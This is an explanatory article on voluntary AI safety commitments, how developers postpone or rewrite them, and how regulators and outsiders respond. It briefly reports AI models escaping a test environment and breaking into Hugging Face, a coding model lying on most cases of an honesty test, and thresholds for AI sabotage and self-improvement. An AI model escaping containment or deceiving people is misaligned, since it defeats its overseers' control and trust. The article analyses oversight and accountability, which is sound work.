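# Enforcing Voluntary AI Safety Commitments That Companies Postpone or Rewrite

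## Voluntary safety commitments and the bodies that respond when they slip

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers to limit the dangers of their models. A company typically promises to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, protect the model's files from theft, publish its rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough, and hold the model back if it is not. Governments began collecting these promises in 2023 to fill the gap until laws were in place. Companies have since postponed or rewritten some of them, and regulators have had to work out what they can do about it.

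What happens when a company postpones or rewrites a safety commitment depends heavily on the commitment's legal status. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the company to make. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI and six other companies told the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release. A binding commitment is a promise that a regulator has formally accepted, so breaking it has legal consequences. In 2024, for example, Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, by accepting an order not to sell a service that generated customer reviews.

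An undertaking is a promise given to a court or regulator, usually to stop or avoid a legal case. The social network X gave one to Ireland's High Court in 2024, when it agreed to stop using certain posts by European users to train its chatbot Grok. A legislature imposes a statutory duty whether or not a company has promised anything. For instance, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which sets out the risks the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

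The differences matter most when a company changes its mind. It can drop a voluntary commitment by editing a web page, but it must ask the regulator to release it from a binding one. To get out of an undertaking, it must usually go back to whoever received the undertaking, and it cannot excuse itself from a statutory duty.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have both staff and outsiders "red-team" their models (deliberately attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share what they learned about risks with governments and one another, guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders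 who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated pictures and sound, publish reports on what each model can and cannot do, research harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises an "important bridge to government action". Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

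Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. A company either publishes a report for each significant new model or does not, but it is harder to know what would break a promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on thirty yes-or-no questions that had to be written for the study, because the original text gave no test for whether a company had done enough. The average score was just over half.

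The scope is also narrower than it looks. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than any the industry has released, so a company that only caught up with the leader had promised nothing about its new model. Wang and colleagues point out that the September version changed the comparison to the company's own best model, which closes that gap for the later signatories. The detailed testing regime applies to "major public releases", so a model that a company uses only internally can fall outside it.

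### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next large set of promises went further because it included a pledge to stop. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" here means the most advanced general-purpose models). Sixteen organisations agreed to them, including most of the American signatories of 2023, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

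AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each organisation had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. The framework had to name thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. If nothing could keep a model's risks below those thresholds, the organisations committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

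That is a strong sentence, but the surrounding text weakens it in two ways. First, the company itself assesses whether the remaining risk is below the threshold, and although its home government may have a say in where the threshold lies, no outsider has a veto. Second, the organisations' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve, provided that they publish an update with their reasons. The pledge not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that even the pledge may evolve, as long as it publishes its reasons.

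The clause does at least distinguish usefully between deferral and quiet revision. Deferral means moving a promised date later while keeping the promise, and a company that does this openly and gives reasons has an arguable defence under the Seoul text. Quiet revision means changing a promise's text or meaning without drawing attention to the change. A signatory that does this to its framework breaks the Seoul commitments, even if the new wording is sensible.

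In the text, the organisations "undertake" to develop their models responsibly, but this is not an undertaking in the legal sense because they did not give it to a court or regulator.

### How a safety framework works

Safety frameworks are older than the Seoul deadline. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic (2023) published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and METR counted twelve published frameworks.

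Most voluntary safety commitments follow the same steps. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards. It then tests the model, trying to draw out its full abilities, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look harmless. If the model has reached the threshold, or might have, the developer adds safeguards such as limits on access, filters against misuse, or tighter security around the model's weights. Then it decides whether to release the model, delay it, or stop working on it.

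OpenAI went through these steps with a model called Astra in the summer of 2026. Under the two main thresholds in OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them even during development. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that the model can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human help.

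In August OpenAI announced that Astra had done well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI did not wait for a final answer before pausing all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the weights. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

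The system worked more or less as designed here, and OpenAI gave something up. The company also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. But the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework as its models approached the old thresholds. OpenAI described the changes as a tightening, and the pauses support that description. The system's weak point is still that one company wrote the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards, made the decision and was writing the next version.

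Developers normally revise these documents. Anthropic had issued eight versions of its policy by May 2026, including a complete rewrite that February, and it publishes a log of the changes. Some developers also include a competitor clause, which lets them relax their safeguards if rivals release risky models without comparable protections.

Some frameworks also lack the Seoul pledge's promise to halt development under certain conditions. METR found such conditions in only eight of the twelve. The other four came from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, all of which had signed the pledge.

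### Why a promise to a government is not normally enforceable

The newest set of safety commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under it, a company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an outside auditor, and has independent board members read the results. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding",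 as the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes.

Contract law is part of the reason a government can't simply sue over a broken commitment. In common-law countries such as the US and Britain, a promise generally becomes a contract only when the other side gives something in return, and the White House gave the AI companies nothing that a court would count. Judges also look for signs that the parties did not mean to be legally bound, and the 2023 text has many. For example, the commitments are "voluntary", and companies "intend" them to last until regulations on the same issues come into force. A court will sometimes hold a company to a bare promise if somebody reasonably relied on it and lost out, but a government would probably struggle to show that it had lost anything.

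Enforcement is also limited by law, because an agency can impose only the penalties that a statute gives it, and no statute lets the White House fine a company for breaking the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues point out a more basic problem, which is that nobody set up a way to check whether the companies were keeping their promises. On the day the commitments were announced, the Associated Press story in Fortune (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

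Voluntary promises have advantages, because companies can try different methods and the same promise can apply in countries with very different legal systems. The 2023 text acknowledged that it was "only a first step" towards binding obligations, but the US still has no such obligations at the federal level. In November 2026 members of Congress were still debating a bill to require independent security audits. Even the regime that Trump ordered in June 2026 for government review of new models before release is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

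### Who can respond

A regulator can therefore act on a broken safety promise only if the same conduct violates some other law. Several bodies enforce such laws.

| Body | What it can order |
|---|---|
| Consumer-protection authorities, such as the FTC | An end to deceptive or unfair practices, with penalties if the company breaks the order |
| US state attorneys general | Nothing directly; they ask a court for an order to stop, and for money |
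| Competition authorities, such as the European Commission | An end to anti-competitive conduct, with fines; they can also make a company's offered commitments binding |
| Data-protection authorities, such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission | A temporary or permanent ban on using personal data, with fines |
| EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models | Through the Commission, extra safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model in the EU, with fines |

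Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all qualify. The AI Office is the only body in the table whose main job is to supervise such models. The others can act on AI safety only through laws on honest advertising, fair competition or personal data, so they may have no power over a safety promise that falls outside those laws.

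The biggest attempt so far to enforce AI safety claims through existing law came on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In July, some of the company's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of violating state consumer law by misleading consumers about how safely it tests its models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. He did not sue OpenAI for breaking its promises to the White House or in Seoul. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised better safeguards. The court has not yet ruled.

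The FTC has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies. But in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the agency to review its existing orders and seek to undo any that unduly burden AI innovation.

### Accept, renegotiate or prohibit

When a company postpones or rewrites a commitment, one of a regulator's three options is to accept the change. For a voluntary commitment, this usually requires no decision, since the new date or wording simply takes effect. A binding commitment requires a formal release, which the FTC has already granted in an AI case by setting aside its order against Rytr. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* cites that decision as a sign of the agency's retreat from theories that might burden innovation.

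A regulator can renegotiate, giving the company more time or looser wording in return for something else, such as a temporary safeguard or a standstill, a period in which the company may not act until the regulator has reviewed its plans. This only works if the company has something to fear from refusing. Outsiders can also press for new terms. In EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026), a coalition of more than fifty labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to reopen the deal that had let OpenAI complete its conversion to a for-profit structure.

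A regulator can also prohibit the conduct or ask a court to do so. Bonta wants an order that would make OpenAI stop violating the law and test and develop its models safely. To get it, he has to prove that OpenAI broke California law, and a broken promise is not enough on its own. If a regulator finds no legal violation behind a broken voluntary commitment, it can complain in public, but the legal effect is the same as if it had accepted the change.

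## How commitments are postponed, reinterpreted and rewritten

A company can weaken a safety commitment without withdrawing it. It can miss a deadline, decide that a rule does not cover a particular product, interpret an awkward phrase in its own favour, or rewrite the whole document. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* documents cases at xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The article is openly critical and comes from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, so the companies' own explanations are also worth considering.

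### Missed dates

Under the Seoul commitments, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was due to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft that month, but according to Gallagher the draft consisted largely of placeholders. A more complete version came out in August, six months late, and xAI released two new generations of its Grok model in between. Gallagher reports no explanation from the company.

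Because xAI had a draft to point to on the day of the deadline, anyone who wanted to complain had to argue about how finished a framework needs to be. The Seoul text more or less settles that question, since it requires companies to name their thresholds, but nobody was responsible for checking that they did so.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest model tests three days after the three-month interval in its policy ended. It had used the extra days to improve the tests. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one pushed staff to test often rather than well. That is a fair reason, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse voluntarily, but a company that sets its own deadlines can easily respond to a missed one by extending it.

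### Narrowed scope

xAI's August framework did contain something that most frameworks lack, which is a number. MASK is a test of honesty that checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise gives as true. Under the framework, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK.

One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a system acts on its own, as coding agents do.

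xAI's argument isn't absurd, because people mostly use a coding model to write code and not to ask it what is true. But if the company wanted to exempt coding models, it could have written the exemption into a document that was a week old. The limit was also generous to begin with. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, which means that a model can lie in almost half of the test cases and still pass.

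### Disputed wording

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the company's first model at the High level for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in case the model pursued goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

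OpenAI said in its defence that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI companies' safety documents, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

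Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards could stay off indefinitely, because they depend on a finding about long-range autonomy and the company says it has no robust way to evaluate that capability. In February, OpenAI left the safeguards off despite this uncertainty. Later that year, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it tightened security before it had an answer.

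Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. As Gallagher points out, no independent body settles such disputes about safety frameworks before a model ships, so OpenAI interpreted its own wording. The case also comes close to a quiet revision because, although OpenAI published the problem, someone who read only the introduction would have come away with the wrong idea.

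### Relying on an older model's tests

Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

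The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it had run further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (the developer's report of a model's test results). Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model, and that the public had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

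The inference is plausible, but nobody outside Google can confirm it, and the further evaluations may have been thorough. Even on Google's own account, though, a score that more than doubles would seem to meet its promise's test of a material rise in performance, whichever underlying model produced it. Google could answer that solving abstract puzzles is not a dangerous ability. That may well be right, but the promise was not limited to dangerous abilities.

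### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause weakens a promise in advance by letting a company relax its requirements in response to a rival. OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It promised that before using the clause, it would confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

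Those conditions provide some protection, particularly the public acknowledgement, but the one about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the total risk, so the condition is easiest to meet in the situation that triggers the clause. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

Anthropic has widened an originally narrow exception in its safety policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy let it do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic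 would then press the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and it made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reversed the clause. In earlier versions, Anthropic started from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals fell short. It now starts from more modest safeguards and promises to go further in particular situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

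Anthropic promises to delay such a model if it is clearly ahead and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until the company can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises a delay if all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and its own protections are worse than theirs. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

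There is a large gap between these situations. If two companies are close together and one of them is careless, neither promise of delay applies. Most people who worry about AI competition have this kind of race in mind, and a company in one will seldom have "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals' unreleased models anyway.

### Anthropic's open rewrite

Anthropic had revised its promises before, and less openly. Its 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company committed to defining level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promised definition was missing. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds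 for level 4, but it still had not published the "warning sign" tests included in the original promise.

In the March 2025 entry of its policy's changelog, Anthropic explained that it had decided not to keep the commitment because thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels. But in its website summary of the same update, it mentioned only the looser replacement commitment, so someone who relied on the summary would not have known that Anthropic had dropped the original one.

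The rewrite of 24 February 2026, version 3.0, changed far more, and Anthropic announced it with a long explanation. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model until its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. The table lists the main changes, based on the new text and the comparison by Williams and Freund.

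| Subject | Before the rewrite | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to stop if safeguards were inadequate | Dropped, except in the competitor situations above |
| ASL-3 safeguards, already in use | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security against state-backed theft of model weights | Required for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels beyond current abilities | Set out for the next level only |
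| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, with a duty at the first to show that risks were acceptable | One threshold, at the higher level; showing safety is an industry recommendation |
| Other risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological, plus sabotage by AI systems |
| Future safety work | Broad standards without a detailed plan | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
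| Reporting | Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones |

Williams and Freund credit Anthropic for not lowering any existing safeguard, but the company weakened its commitment to build stronger ones. It gave no reason for dropping radiological and nuclear risks from its commitments, though Williams and Freund suggest it may no longer expect these risks to lead to a catastrophe.

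Most of the internal oversight remains. Anthropic has an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches, and a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The board still has to approve changes. Outside experts must review the content of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers and trustees decide whether those two conditions are met.

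Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but passing does not show that they are dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models were available by the time the trial finished. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some of the highest safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers SL5, the top level on its security scale, "currently not possible".

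These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. Ambiguity is an argument against fixed thresholds, but a cautious company could respond to it by pausing earlier, and Anthropic says it did apply the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. RAND's remark strongly supports the change to SL5, but it doesn't cover SL4, the level below, which the rewrite also turned into an industry recommendation.

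### Later versions and the first crossing

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026, and some of the changes tightened it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to disclose every redaction it makes in a public report. It also states that the company would strongly consider pausing even where the policy does not require a pause.

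Other changes loosened the policy or are hard to classify. Version 3.0 promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, while version 3.4 promises them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of the material, but it had relied on those staff to object if a public report left out too much. Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In February the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a team make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Since May it has covered models that can stand in for scarce world-class experts, and the weapons need only be comparable to COVID-19. The first change seems to make the threshold harder to reach, and the second seems to make it easier.

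The threshold for automated AI research has changed the most. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the two old thresholds, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks as a precaution. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and kept only the higher one, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

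Version 3.4 replaced this with two tests, either of which is enough. The first is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is whether progress runs at twice the rate the company would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen under those conditions. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

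The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If overall progress is steady or slowing, the threshold does not count as crossed, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of its successors, and that this has proved difficult to define. That explanation is believable, but Anthropic was also choosing where to draw the line while its models approached it.

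METR, an outside group, tested the threshold in the autumn. Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks, and METR published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also compared the evidence with Anthropic's August Risk Report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster.

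METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But days after METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model had not triggered the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic could not be confident of this when METR's central estimate was 1.9 times, with a range up to 3. That estimate was for a later internal model, which partly answers the objection, although Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in ability.

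Anthropic seems to have changed its position on whether the company as a whole has reached the AI self-improvement threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, warned investors in an amended filing that it might soon reach it. By 10 November the wording had become "has met", and Anthropic had activated part of its policy by the eve of the share sale. Both details come second-hand from Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article that cites other outlets, including the Financial Times.

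If that is right, Anthropic admitted reaching the threshold despite repeatedly redefining it, but the consequences are now much milder. Under the old policy, a model that crossed the threshold would have needed stronger safeguards, and Anthropic had implied that it would pause if it lacked them. Under version 3.4, it must pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse detailed records of its AI development, and submit heavily redacted Risk Reports to outside review. It has to stop only if one of the competitor situations applies.

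### How well companies keep their promises overall

A handful of cases can't show how common these practices are. The broadest measurement remains the study by Wang and colleagues of the companies that signed the White House commitments. Scores varied widely around an average of 52%, with OpenAI's the highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

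Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they disclose publicly. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score zero, so the result on model weights is better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security. The study also measured companies against the White House text, so it does not capture what happened in most of the cases above. A company that weakened its own framework and then followed the weaker version would lose no points.

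According to Gallagher, the International AI Safety Report 2026, guided by more than 100 experts, found that twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It also found that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were limited.

Anthropic's Roadmap is a small test of whether non-binding goals do any good. By April 2026 the company had completed two of them, launching its experimental security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. A harder goal was to build a method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. The company had called this a research problem and claimed only moderate confidence in achieving it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports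 that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months ahead of the target date. However, Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result itself.

### Why promises weaken

Most companies' explanations are ultimately about competition. A developer that pauses bears all the resulting loss of sales and ground, but reduces the danger to the public only by its own share. If three developers are equally advanced and equally risky, one that stops removes at most a third of the risk, and perhaps less if its customers move to the other two. All three might prefer that everyone pause, yet each might still have reason to continue, which economists call a collective-action problem.

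Anthropic bases version 3.0 on this argument and adds that a pause could make matters worse, because the least careful developers would set the pace while the careful ones lost their ability to do safety research. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported. Coxon, a researcher who left the company in September 2026, gave much the same explanation, but as a criticism. In CTV News' *They're playing with our lives*, Coxon calls Anthropic's efforts genuine but describes its staff as "locked in a race" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

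Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted the outcome in July 2024. They argued that companies would discard scaling policies once these became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. On that view, founders' good intentions make little difference.

A second incentive affects capability tests: if crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, the company has a reason to find that it has not crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, said that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. But the tests leave a lot of room for judgment, and a company could skew the results without being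 dishonest, for instance by demanding a little more evidence before accepting an unwelcome answer.

The competition argument has limits, because companies do sometimes hold back alone. OpenAI postponed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in 2026, and Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly that spring because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Sceptics quoted by Scientific American suspect that such announcements are partly business strategy, but the models did stay off the market for a while. Any developer can also use the argument by pointing to a rival it considers less careful, and if all of them do, no one ever has to stop.

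It also implies that companies should strongly want regulation. Williams and Freund think Anthropic advocates for it less than the company's own reasoning requires. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace across the industry and proposed regulation. Until regulation arrived, he wanted the labs to cooperate voluntarily, with a legal waiver from the US government, according to the Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* But critics point to a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. One critic, Nathan Calvin, complained that it would override significant parts of state law, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices that Anthropic had made for safety, including its support for California's SB 53 and its delay of Mythos. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,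 Mowshowitz interprets the company's share-sale documents to mean that it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will not slow down unless the industry does.

### Whether an honest rewrite is better than a broken promise

Karnofsky defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably.

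Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later came to accept it. As they see it, Anthropic had three options if it could not build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and later use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise in advance, explain why, and add something in return. They prefer the third. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they value the Risk Reports because these cover some internal models and explain why the company went ahead.

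In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it was not going to keep its word, but maintains that the company still broke promises people had relied on, which makes future agreements harder both between labs and with governments. Williams and Freund partly agree, writing that Anthropic let people think the pause commitment was binding and failed to correct them. In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz describes version 3.0 as a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time, so that everything depends on trusting the company.

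A company that releases a model in breach of a clear promise risks a scandal and perhaps a regulator's attention. Once it drops the promise, it can publish a report admitting high risk, release the model anyway, and still comply with its policy. Williams and Freund expect a much weaker public reaction in the second case. They add that an actual pause would have warned everyone else more credibly than a report can.

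Anthropic was right to be open about the change, and the ASL-4 episode shows how much worse it is not to be. But openness does not make the change a good one, and the three options omit a fourth, which is to replace the pledge with smaller promises that the company can keep unconditionally. Williams and Freund suggest some themselves, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before deploying models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could have made these promises whatever its rivals did, so the collective-action problem does not explain their absence.

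Many other developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that these developers will copy the retreat without adopting the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

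## How outsiders find out that a commitment has changed

Before anyone can respond to a changed or broken commitment, the change has to leave a trace, and somebody has to read that trace and tell a body with the power to act. Any of these steps can fail. With GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders spotted the problem on page 29 of OpenAI's safety report, but the last step failed because nobody had the authority to act on their complaints.

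| Source | What it can show | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new versions of a document | Changes of wording, and roughly when they happened | Changes in staff or practice behind the same words | The company, though anyone can keep copies |
| A model's safety report, read against the framework | Steps the company skipped, or explained away | Models without a report; tests that nobody ran | The company |
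| Outside reviewers | Whether internal evidence supports public claims | Whatever the company keeps off limits or redacts | Shared, but the company grants access |
| Staff | Warnings and decisions that never reached the public | Matters outside their own work | The employee, who may lose a job over it |
| Compulsory demands for documents | What people inside knew, and when | What nobody wrote down or kept | The regulator or court |

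### Comparing published versions

The easiest method is to keep old copies of a company's documents and compare them with the new ones. Gallagher explains that The Midas Project uses a public dashboard called Watchtower to track changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Changelogs also help, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish changes to their frameworks. But the company writes the changelog and decides what to emphasise. Anthropic's website summary of its March 2025 update didn't mention that the company had dropped its ASL-4 promise, though the full changelog did.

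Comparing versions of a framework can't reveal a change that leaves its text the same. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. Those groups may do the work just as well, but someone who tracks only the framework's text would miss the reorganisation.

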